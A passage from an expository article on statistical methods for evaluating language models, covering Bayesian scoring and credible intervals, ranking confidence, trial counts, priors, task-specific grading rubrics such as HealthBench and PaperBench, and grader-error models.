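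When answers are either right or wrong, each question has one unknown probability $p$ of a right answer. A uniform prior treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before any answers are seen. If $s$ of the $N$ answers are right, the chance of that result is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^{N-s}$. Multiplying by the uniform prior leaves the shape of this curve unchanged, and its mean is $(s+1)/(N+2)$. Three right answers out of four therefore give an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67, rather than 0.75.

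The Dirichlet distribution extends this to any number of categories. Its density is proportional to

$$\prod_k p_k^{\,a_k-1}$$

where the positive numbers $a_k$ set its shape. If they are all 1, every way of dividing the probability among the categories is equally plausible, which is the uniform prior again. Raising one $a_k$ favours that category, and raising all of them concentrates the distribution.

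The chance of the observed counts is proportional to $\prod_k p_k^{\,n_k}$. Multiplying this by the prior gives $\prod_k p_k^{\,n_k+a_k-1}$, which is another Dirichlet distribution with $a_k+n_k$ in place of $a_k$. Each $a_k$ therefore works like a number of imaginary answers that the evaluator has already seen.

Under the uniform prior, add 1 to every count and call the result $\nu_{ik}$. The total for each question is $T = N + K$. The posterior mean of $p_{ik}$ is $m_{ik} = \nu_{ik}/T$, and the Dirichlet distribution has known variances and covariances:

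$$\mathrm{Var}(p_{ik}) = \frac{m_{ik}(1-m_{ik})}{T+1}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(p_{ij},p_{ik}) = -\frac{m_{ij}\,m_{ik}}{T+1}$$

The covariance is negative because a higher chance of one grade leaves less for the others. Putting these into the weighted sum gives the mean $s_i$ and variance $v_i$ of the score on question $i$:

$$s_i = \sum_k w_k m_{ik}, \qquad v_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k^2 m_{ik} - s_i^2}{T+1}$$

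The posteriors for different questions are independent, so the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for the whole set follow from

$$\mu = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_i v_i$$

Hariri and colleagues get the same formulas from a longer derivation that uses a generating function. The formulas are exact for any number of questions and trials. With many questions, the posterior is close to a bell curve, so $\mu \pm 1.96\sigma$ is approximately a 95% credible interval, which contains the true score with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

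### Eight answers by hand

Suppose a model writes four photo programs and four bus essays, and a grader marks each one wrong (0 points), partial (0.5) or correct (1).

| | Wrong | Partial | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo program: count | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Photo program: count plus 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bus essay: count | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bus essay: count plus 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Here $T$ = 4 + 3 = 7. The posterior mean is (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4)/7 = 5/7 for the photo program and (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 2)/7 = 3/7 for the essay. The overall mean is 4/7, or 0.571.

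The weighted mean of the squared photo scores is (0.25 × 2 + 1 × 4)/7 = 0.643. Subtracting the squared mean, (5/7)² = 0.510, leaves 0.133, and dividing by $T+1$ = 8 gives a variance of 0.0166. The same steps give 0.0217 for the essay. The variance of the overall score is (0.0166 + 0.0217)/4 = 0.0096, so the standard deviation is about 0.098.

Eight answers give very little information about this model, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.38 to 0.76. The bell curve used to calculate it is a rough approximation with only two questions.

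### The same order as the plain average

The plain average of the eight grades is 0.625, higher than the posterior mean of 0.571. The uniform prior has pulled the score towards the middle. If $a$ is the plain average and $\bar{w}$ is the average of the category weights, then

$$\mu = \frac{N a + K \bar{w}}{N + K}$$

In the example this is (4 × 0.625 + 3 × 0.5)/7 = 4/7. When every model has the same number of trials, the same categories and the same weights, only $a$ differs between models, and a higher $a$ always means a higher $\mu$. The Bayesian method therefore ranks models exactly as the plain average does, as Hariri and colleagues prove, but it also provides the interval.

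Multiplying $\sigma$ by $(N+K)/N$ puts the interval on the scale of the plain average too. In the example, this gives 0.171 and an interval from about 0.29 to 0.96. That looks much less precise than 0.38 to 0.76, but both intervals come from the same eight grades. The gap between two models, divided by its standard deviation, is the same on either scale.

Ranking by posterior mean can differ from ranking by average when one model gets more trials than another. Suppose a second model averages 0.61 over 40 trials per question. Its posterior mean is (40 × 0.61 + 3 × 0.5)/43 = 0.602, so it ranks above the first model despite its lower average. Trial counts can become unequal in practice because Hariri and colleagues also suggest adding trials only where they are needed. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) takes that idea further by using a posterior for each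 question to choose which one to ask next, and it needed fewer answers than spreading them evenly across questions.

### When to declare a winner

Hariri and colleagues offer a simple rule: don't declare a winner when the credible intervals overlap. They also give a formula for testing the difference directly. If two models have posterior means $\mu$ and $\mu'$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$, then

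$$z = \frac{|\mu-\mu'|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}}$$

and the probability that the models are in the right order, which they call the ranking confidence, is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. At $z$ = 1.645 it is 95%.

Requiring that the two 95% intervals not overlap is stricter than requiring 95% confidence in the ranking. Suppose both models have standard deviation $s$. Each 95% interval extends 1.96$s$ either side of its mean, so the intervals separate only when the means are 3.92$s$ apart. The standard deviation of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, not $2s$, because the errors partly cancel. A 95% interval for the difference therefore excludes zero once the gap reaches 1.96 × 1.414$s$ = 2.77$s$. Ranking confidence is one-sided, so it reaches 95% at a gap of 2.33$s$.

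With a gap of 3$s$, for example, the intervals overlap, but the ranking confidence is 98%. Since the standard deviation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, waiting for the intervals to separate takes about twice as many trials as testing the difference.

The stricter overlap rule has some merit on a long leaderboard. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, a two-sided 95% test would still show a difference in nine or ten pairs on average, compared with about one under the overlap rule. For a choice between two models, though, the overlap rule needs more answers than the test to detect the same difference.

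Hariri and colleagues use the difference test in their own rankings, giving neighbouring models the same rank if $z$ is below 1.645. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, this placed 20 models in 11 ranks. Models with the same rank can still differ clearly, because ties can form a chain. If three models are spaced 2$s$ apart, each ties with its neighbour ($z$ = 1.41) and all three share a rank, even though the first is clearly better than the third ($z$ = 2.83).

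### How many trials it takes

Hariri and colleagues used a simulation to find out how many trials a close comparison needs. They represented each of 11 models as 30 biased coins, one per question. Two of the models had true average success rates of 0.608 and 0.6213, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. After 80 trials per question, the ranking put these two in the right order 83.7% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence in the ranking took about 199 trials per question, or nearly 6,000 answers from each model, and few evaluators could pay people to grade that many essays.

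The researchers also compared their method with Pass@k on real contest problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $N$ answers to a question are right, the usual estimate is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With four answers, Pass@2 is 1 whether three or all four are right, while the average is higher when all four are right. Pass@2 makes more sense for code, where a programmer can run several attempts and keep one that works, than for essays, where somebody would have to read them all.

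For 11 models, Hariri and colleagues resampled the 80 recorded trials 100,000 times and noted when the ranking first matched the full 80-trial ranking and stayed that way. The mean numbers of trials on two of the contests were:

| Contest | Bayesian score | Best version of Pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| HMMT'25 (Harvard–MIT) | 44.2 | 69.5 |
| BrUMO'25 (Brown University) | 27.1 | 48.5 |

The plain average would have done as well as the Bayesian score, since both rank the models in the same order. The comparison is also biased against Pass@k, because the target was the ranking by average score. Pass@k measures something slightly different and may rank models differently no matter how many trials are run.

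Matching an entire ranking is also a demanding test. After only 10 trials, the rank correlation with the 80-trial ranking was above 0.90 on all four contests. But on AIME'25, the ranking in the worst resamples had not settled after 80 trials, and with all 20 models this happened on every contest.

### Priors from earlier evaluations

The prior does not have to be uniform. An evaluator who has grades from $D$ trials of an older version of a model can add them to the starting counts, so that each old answer counts as much as a new one.

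Hariri and colleagues tested this on eight simulated models and 50,000 random sets of updates to them. The updates changed the ranking in about 86% of cases, but the old and new rankings were still similar (mean rank correlation 0.88). When there were only a few new trials, old results made the ranking more accurate. As new trials accumulated, a small prior did little harm, but 16 old trials per question made the ranking less accurate than it would have been without them, because they still outweighed the evidence about the updated models. With three categories, 16 old trials and 4 new ones, for example, 16 of the 23 counts come from the old model.

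In a later test on real models, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, took one extra answer per question from each of 20 models by greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable next word. They used these answers as the prior for ordinary, more random answers. With one ordinary trial per question, the prior made rankings steadier on all four contests, cutting the standard deviation of their agreement with the 80-trial ranking by 16–52%. Average agreement rose on three contests but fell on HMMT'25, the hardest. When the researchers pooled all four, average agreement fell from 0.865 to 0.786.

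A prior can therefore make a ranking more repeatable but less accurate. The researchers recommend the uniform prior unless a small pilot has shown that greedy and ordinary answers rank the models similarly. The same caution seems sensible when using an older model's results as a prior, especially if the update was meant to fix a particular weakness.

### Small samples

Many evaluators report a simpler interval, the observed proportion plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this interval on simulated benchmarks with known accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. These intervals can also extend past 100%, and they have zero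 width when a model gets everything right. The Wilson interval (a formula from 1927) and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior both performed well on small samples.

Hariri and colleagues cite this result in support of their own uniform prior. However, the two priors apply to different things. Bowyer and colleagues put one uniform prior on the model's overall accuracy, while Hariri and colleagues put a separate one on every question. Suppose a model answers 30 questions once each and gets them all right:

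| Method | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 1.00 to 1.00 |
| Wilson | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Uniform prior on overall accuracy | 0.89 to 1.00 |
| Uniform prior on each question | 0.58 to 0.75 |

The last interval isn't believable. A model with an average success rate of 0.75 would get all 30 right at most about once in 5,600 attempts. Thirty independent flat priors add up to a strong assumption that the average is near one half, just as the average of 30 random numbers between 0 and 1 usually is. One answer per question is too little data to outweigh that assumption. Adding questions makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows while the bias towards one half stays the same.

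The prior has more influence when there are more categories. Under the five-category scheme for programs, essays and experiments, with weights of 0, −2, 0, 1 and 2, a model that answered every question once and correctly would have a posterior mean of only 0.5 out of 2.

None of this affects rankings when all models have the same number of trials, and with 80 trials and two categories the pull is at most 1.2 percentage points. It matters for rubric grading, where an evaluator may be able to have people read only three or four answers per question. With one answer per question, the evaluator can avoid the problem by adding 1 to each category's total over the whole benchmark, as Bowyer and colleagues do in an example with four categories. With several answers per question, pooling creates a different problem, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

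### The choice of questions

The interval of Hariri and colleagues describes uncertainty about a model's score on the benchmark's questions, but someone choosing a model usually cares about its score on other questions of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy".

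Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the formula for the second kind of uncertainty. Let $B$ be the variance of the model's true success rate from one question to another, and $W$ the average variance of a single answer to a given question. If the questions are a random sample, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{B + W/N}{M}$$

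More trials shrink only the second term. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of a large pool of tasks and 30% of the time on the other half, so that $B$ = 0.09 and $W$ = 0.15. With 50 tasks from that pool, the standard deviations (in percentage points) are:

| Trials per task | Score on these 50 tasks | Score on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 4.4 |
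| 100 | 0.5 | 4.3 |

After 100 trials per task, an interval calculated for the fixed tasks would be about eight times too narrow for the pool. One answer to each of 200 tasks would give a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is smaller than 5,000 answers to the same 50 tasks would give.

Real data show the same limit. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each, under two prompts. In about 80% of cases, a model passed a problem all five times or failed it all five times. Compared with a single run, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Simply pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems and twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set. With correct intervals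 for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

New tasks cost money, however. If a new task costs $c_p$ and an extra answer costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues put the best number of trials at

$$\sqrt{\frac{W\,c_p}{B\,c_g}}$$

In the example above, if writing a task costs as much as generating and grading 20 answers, the best number of answers per task is about six. Human grading makes each answer more expensive, so it favours fewer answers per task and more tasks.

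Repeating answers helps more when comparing two models on the same questions, because the difficulty they share cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds that in such comparisons, randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for a significant result if the analysis uses single answers and doesn't pair the models' results by question. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2–4.

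All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, examined a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual nominal 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates but only 51% of the time with 10. A benchmark of 100 persuasive essays might have the same weakness if 10 of them share a topic, such as bus fares.

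### Errors in the grades

The formulas treat every grade as correct. If the judge grades each new answer independently, its random errors add to the spread of the grades, and the interval reflects them. A consistent error shifts the whole interval instead.

Suppose a model writes essays on 30 topics and every essay deserves "partial", for a true score of 0.5, but the judge is too lenient and marks a quarter of them "correct". After 80 trials per topic, the interval would run from about 0.61 to 0.63, and more trials would only narrow it around 0.625.

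Hariri and colleagues' follow-up includes a real case in which a stable ranking differed from the ranking by correctness. The researchers ranked 11 models from one trial per question under eight category schemes. Verifier-Only, which relies entirely on a small model's assessment of each answer, gave the most repeatable ranking, with a correlation of 0.897 with its own 80-trial ranking. But it agreed least with the ranking by correctness, at 0.824. Without an answer key, an evaluator would need expert labels to detect or correct such an error.

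## The view that criteria must be written for each task

Even with the five-category scheme, someone had to decide what counted as wrong or partial in each task. Supporters of task-specific rubrics think such decisions are most of the work of grading. They argue that in medicine, law and research, the quality of an answer depends on specifics, such as the right dose for this patient or the right deadline in this court. A general criterion like "is accurate and complete" doesn't include these specifics, so only a grader who already knows them can apply it.

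*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots. A user is treating a haemophilia patient with a bleeding joint, whose blood pressure keeps dropping despite treatment. The researchers' own AI medical assistant recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but never told the user to call for emergency help. A grader without medical training might well pass that answer. HealthBench's criteria for this conversation award 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and deduct 10 for failing to say it. Almost anyone can apply those two criteria, so a physician's knowledge is needed only to write them, not to grade each answer.

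Some evidence for this view comes from law. Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, reviews studies of automatic graders and concludes that task-specific content does more than anything else to bring judge models close to human graders. In one of the studies, GradeLegal, GPT-5 graded German law exams. Without a sample solution or a grading scheme, its agreement with human graders was 0.31 in criminal law and 0.58 in public law, measured by weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With both, agreement rose to 0.60 and 0.91. But the study had only 87 exam scripts, and the same materials lowered GPT-5.1's agreement with human graders.

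The details specific to a task can be in a reference solution instead of the rubric. In BenGER, another study that Nagl reviews, a judge model scored German case solutions on ten general criteria, but it also saw a reference solution to each case. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. A general rubric may therefore be enough if the grader also has a good reference solution, though someone still has to write one for every task.

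### HealthBench

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation, according to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark for law and finance. Physicians wrote the criteria, which award up to 10 points each for useful content and deduct up to 10 each for errors and harmful advice.

A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score $s_j$ for conversation $j$ is the points earned, after deductions, divided by the sum of the positive points, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's formula but without the lower limit of 0. The overall score for $n$ conversations is

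$$S = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j\right)$$

Suppose someone asks whether to take iron tablets. The rubric gives 5 points for suggesting a blood test first and 3 for mentioning side effects, and takes off 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that suggests the test but also recommends an unsafe dose scores (5 − 4)/(5 + 3) = 1/8. Without the unsafe recommendation, it would score 5/8.

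The haemophilia rubric also awards 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor. The assistant earned the 7 and lost 10, for a score of −3/25, or −0.12. If its first sentence had told the user to call for help, it would have scored 17/25, or 0.68. The omission counts twice, as a missed reward and as a penalty, which seems reasonable when a patient may be bleeding to death.

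Evaluators handle negative scores in different ways. The formula above, which *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes as the official one, averages all the scores and raises the average to zero if it is negative. Ravichandran and colleagues' published procedure raises each negative score to zero before averaging. A model that scores 0.5 on half of the conversations and −0.5 on the other half gets 0 by the first method and 0.25 by the second. The second method therefore hides part of the harm that the negative points were meant to capture.

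The judge also needs a rule for criteria that give examples. A criterion might require the answer to say that iron can upset the stomach, "such as" by causing nausea or constipation. An answer that mentions only cramps still meets this criterion under the grading instructions, which later versions of *MEDIC* (2024) reprint. If a criterion makes several separate demands, though, the answer must satisfy all of them.

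HealthBench combines task-specific criteria with 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across conversations, and 3,671 conversations have at least one consensus criterion that awards points. Nagl reports that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians on these consensus criteria about as well as physicians agreed with one another. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives HealthBench's agreement as a macro F1 of 0.709. This is encouraging, but the test used the criteria least specific to a single task.

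### Law, finance, code and research reports

PRBench has 1,100 tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law, and 19,356 criteria. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals to write them. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a professional qualification or at least six years' experience. For each criterion, its writer first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number of points within that level. Each criterion was supposed to test one thing and be clear enough that most readers would agree whether an answer met it.

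Separate experts then reviewed the criteria and judged 93.9% of them to be valid. Agreement on the grades was much lower, with a kappa of 0.589 between two experts who graded answers from two models on 101 of the tasks. The average kappa between a judge model and the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. But people still disagreed on grades when the criteria were carefully drafted, even if they accepted those criteria.

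*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) took the approach furthest. An AI agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper by writing all the code from scratch. The benchmark covers only 20 papers, but their rubrics contain 8,316 separate requirements. Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with an author of the paper. Some requirements concern whether the code looks right, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper.

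Each rubric is a tree, with the whole paper at the top and its main findings below. The branches divide until each ends in a single requirement that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. Suppose a paper has two findings, with weights of 2 and 1, and the first has three requirements: correct code (weight 1), a successful run (1) and a matching result (2). If an agent writes correct code and runs it successfully but gets a different result, it scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 on the first finding. If it never attempts the second finding, its final score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0)/3 = 0.33.

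To test the judge, Starace and colleagues graded attempts at five papers by hand and treated those grades as correct. The judge they chose, o3-mini, had an F1 of 0.83, against 0.49 for random guessing. A larger model, o1, reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for o3-mini.

ResearchRubrics covers reports by AI systems that search the web and summarise what they find. It has 101 requests and 2,593 criteria. The people who wrote the criteria had strong backgrounds in science or technology and chose subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists. One person drafted each rubric, a second worked with the first to revise it, and a third did a final review.

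The judges in ResearchRubrics could mark a criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Their macro F1 against human graders was 0.53–0.57 with these three verdicts, but 0.72–0.76 when "partly satisfied" counted as "not satisfied". Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. But some of the difference comes from having more options, as it does with longer grading scales.

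| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task | Authors of the criteria | Judge models' agreement with people (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | 10 | physicians | 0.71 |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | 18 | lawyers and finance professionals | 0.77–0.80 |
| PaperBench | 20 | 8,316 | 416 | the benchmark's makers, with an author of each paper | 0.83 |
| ResearchRubrics | 101 | 2,593 | 26 | people with science or technology backgrounds | 0.72–0.76 |

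The last column doesn't show which rubrics are best, because the judges and answers differed between rubrics. Judges also agree more easily on whether a program ran than on whether legal advice was sound.

Writing benchmarks also have criteria for each request, but models often write them. In *WritingBench* (2025), a language model generates five criteria for each request, and a second model trained as a grader scores the answer on them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the criteria that *R2-Write* used for training. Model-written criteria can check that the bus essay is about 400 words long and addresses the council. It is less clear whether they add the expert knowledge that is supposed to justify writing new criteria for every task.

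### The cost

Good criteria take a long time to write. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks. ResearchRubrics required more than 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours per request. PLawBench, a Chinese legal benchmark in Nagl's review, took about three hours of expert time per question.

The usual reply is that the expert has to write the rubric only once, and a judge model can then apply it to any number of answers. Grading one PaperBench attempt by hand, by contrast, took an expert tens of hours. The initial work may be worthwhile for a benchmark that many developers will use for years, but it is harder to justify for a company that wants to check a chatbot on next week's customer questions.

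The evidence for having a model write the criteria instead is not good. Sharma and colleagues had a model expand their human-written criteria with qualifications and examples. When judges chose between two verdicts, their macro F1 fell by about 20 percentage points, from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples in the human-written criteria raised it by one to three points. Nagl allows a model to draft the rubric if the examiner checks every criterion and weight.

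High costs also tend to limit the number of tasks. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is not many, but say the number is misleading because the benchmark tests thousands of requirements. But those requirements are far from independent. An agent that doesn't supply a script for running its code automatically fails every requirement about runs and results for that paper. The uncertainty about how well an agent would do on other papers therefore depends much more on the number of papers (20) than on the number of requirements (8,316).

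### Good answers that nobody expected

A rubric can reward only what its author thought of, and a good response may have merits that no evaluator anticipated. Zou and Xu, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), make this objection about creative writing. The bus essay, for example, might tell the story of a resident who misses hospital appointments because she can't afford the fare. That story could persuade a council more than a budget would, but it would earn nothing under the criterion "estimates how much fare income the town would lose".

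Professional work has the same problem. One PRBench question asks how a bank can keep enough cash available during a market shock. Its rubric gives 10 points for listing at least three numerical warning signs, so an answer that makes a strong case for watching just two gets none of those points.

The problem is especially serious in law. German examiners are not allowed to mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and well argued, even if it differs from the official one. Nagl recommends giving points for the argument instead of the conclusion, writing separate criteria for foreseeable alternatives, and sending other solutions to a human examiner. The examiner could also award up to a tenth of the points for a sound solution that nobody foresaw, giving a written reason.

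These changes are sensible, but they don't settle how to add up the points. Suppose question A is worth 4 points and question B is worth 6, and B arises only if the answer to A is yes. A student who makes a defensible case for "no" never reaches B. Scoring that student out of 10 gives at most 40%, which penalizes a legitimate answer. Scoring out of 4 could give 100% for much less work. Nagl leaves the choice to the examiner and found no study that had tested an automatic grader on such alternatives.

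### Points that do not add up to quality

An answer can earn most of the available points and still be unacceptable. In a study that Nagl reviews, Karp and colleagues gave a judge model three AI-written judgments from an exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board, along with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. The model gave each judgment 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the exam committee had given them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

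Supporters of detailed criteria can reply that the rubric should have named those errors and attached large penalties to them, as HealthBench does for failing to call for help. Nobody tested whether this would have worked in the Polish case. Penalties also don't guarantee that an answer with a fatal flaw will fail, because enough small successes can outweigh the flaw. ResearchRubrics calls criteria worth 4 or 5 points "mandatory", but adds them and the optional criteria into one total. Two optional criteria worth 3 points each can make up for a missing mandatory one worth 5. As Sharma and colleagues say, a score of 60% might mean dangerous gaps or merely a lack of polish. An evaluator who considers some criteria mandatory should report them separately or fail any answer that misses one.

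The score can even depend on whether the author phrases a requirement as a reward or a penalty. In the iron example, the author could replace the 4-point penalty for an unsafe dose with a 4-point reward for avoiding one. The same answer would then score 5/12, or 0.42, instead of 1/8. Akyürek and colleagues offer a correction for this. If $E$ is the points earned after deductions, $A$ is the sum of the positive points and $P$ is the total of all possible penalties, the corrected score is

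$$\frac{E + P}{A + P}$$

This gives (1 + 4)/(8 + 4) = 5/12 for the original wording and 5/12 for the new one, which has no penalties. The correction never changes which answer scores best on a single task. But it shrinks the differences between answers on tasks with large penalties, so it can change the order of models when an evaluator averages over many tasks. Akyürek and colleagues use it to compare types of criteria but keep the ordinary formula for their main results.

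### Lawyers who compared instead of scoring

JudgmentBench is the most direct challenge to task-specific criteria. In that experiment, lawyers ordered legal answers much better by comparing them than by scoring them with rubrics. The rubrics were the kind this view recommends. Legal experts wrote each one for a single task, with 2 to 26 criteria, and other experts reviewed it.

Yang and colleagues took the 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks ranged from revising a contract clause to outlining a reply brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three levels: "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The instructions for each answer set the same level for six qualities, including depth, precision and nuance.

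The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better answer in each possible pair. The lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. Scoring an answer with the rubric took a median of 4.7 minutes, and comparing a pair took 1.9.

The researchers then combined the lawyers' judgments on each task. The methods put the levels in the intended order on this share of the 30 tasks:

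| Levels | Rubrics | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 60% | 93% |
| Excellent above good | 53% | 83% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 57% | 97% |

The rubrics did little better than chance. On any single criterion, two answers from different levels received the same points about three-quarters of the time. The criteria may have missed what made the better answers better. The answers may also have contained mostly the same details, since one model wrote all of them from the same documents. In that case, a rubric that checks for details should give them similar scores.

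Length also complicates the comparison, because the higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A grader who always picked the longer answer would have been right almost every time. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a new one that was longer than the "excellent" answer, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The share of choices favouring "excellent" fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

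To estimate the role of length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If $L$ is the effect of length and $Q$ is the effect of everything else, then

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703, \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

This gives $L$ = 0.133 and $Q$ = 0.070, so about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. With length balanced, they would have chosen the "excellent" answer 57% of the time. That is only about three points above the 54.2% of individual judgments that the rubrics got right in the full experiment, although the same length test was not applied to the rubrics. Longer legal answers may also be better, so $L$ may not be entirely bias.

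All eight judge models that Yang and colleagues tested also did better with comparisons than with rubric scores. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level answer in 89% of comparisons, but its rubric scores got the order right only 46.5% of the time. GPT-5.4's rubric scores show one way adding points can go wrong. On average, it gave the intermediate, good and excellent answers 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 positive points, which is the right order, but it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Ignoring the deductions raised the share of tasks on which it placed "excellent" above "intermediate" from 37% to 83%, but made little difference for the human graders.

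Nagl objects that the three levels are artificial because the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together, while real answers differ in which issues they cover. Yang and colleagues partly addressed this by generating answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. Having GPT-5.4 compare these answers still produced more correct judgments than the rubrics did (58% against 45%), but no lawyers took part in that test.

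Comparison had no such advantage on real exams. In another study from Nagl's review, Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade 205 student scripts from four American law finals. Its results were no closer to the professor's grades when it compared pairs of scripts using the professor's rubric than when it scored scripts with the rubric. This test may favour rubrics, though, because the professors who wrote them also gave the grades used as the standard.

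## The view that one grade is right and graders depart from it

Two graders will sometimes give the same answer different grades, whether the rubric is general or written for one task. On one view, every answer has a true grade, and a grader who gives a different one has either made a mistake or applied a standard that is too strict or too lenient. An evaluator who knows how each grader tends to err can then use statistics to estimate which grade an answer deserves, or how many answers in a large set deserve to pass.

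Error models treat the true grade as a category and estimate how often each grader gets it wrong. Severity models place answers on a continuous quality scale and estimate how strict each grader is.

### From majority vote to weighted votes

The simplest way to reduce errors is to ask several graders and take the majority verdict. If three graders are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such graders, it is right 90% of the time.

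But a majority vote counts a careless grader as much as a careful one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each grader's error rates and weights the votes accordingly. It represents each grader with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true category and a column for each grade. Each entry is the probability that the grader gives that column's grade to an answer in that row's category. When the only verdicts are "met" and "not met", two numbers describe the grader. Sensitivity is the chance that the grader says "met" when the answer meets the criterion, and specificity is the chance that the grader says "not met" when it doesn't.

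Suppose three graders check whether a photo program handles duplicates, and beforehand it is as likely as not that it does. Two of them have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6, and both say "met". The third has 0.9 for both and says "not met". The probability of these three verdicts is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.049 if the program handles duplicates, and 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.144 if it doesn't. The posterior probability of "met" is therefore

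$$\frac{0.049}{0.049 + 0.144} \approx 0.25$$

The majority verdict is "met", but the program probably doesn't handle duplicates.

Each verdict multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. A "met" from one of the weaker graders multiplies the odds of "met" by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, while a "not met" from the better grader divides them by 9. Four of the weaker graders would have to say "met" to outweigh one "not met" from the better grader. The result also depends on the starting odds. If 80% of such programs handle duplicates, the same three verdicts give a probability of 0.58.

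Evaluators seldom know the error rates in advance. Dawid and Skene's method estimates them from the grades alone by alternating between two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate the probability of each true category for every answer, as in the example.
2. Use these probabilities as a provisional answer key to recalculate the error rates, and the share of answers in each category. In the example, each grader who said "met" gets credit for a quarter of a correct verdict and three-quarters of a wrong one.

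Majority votes can supply the first answer key, and the steps repeat until the numbers settle.

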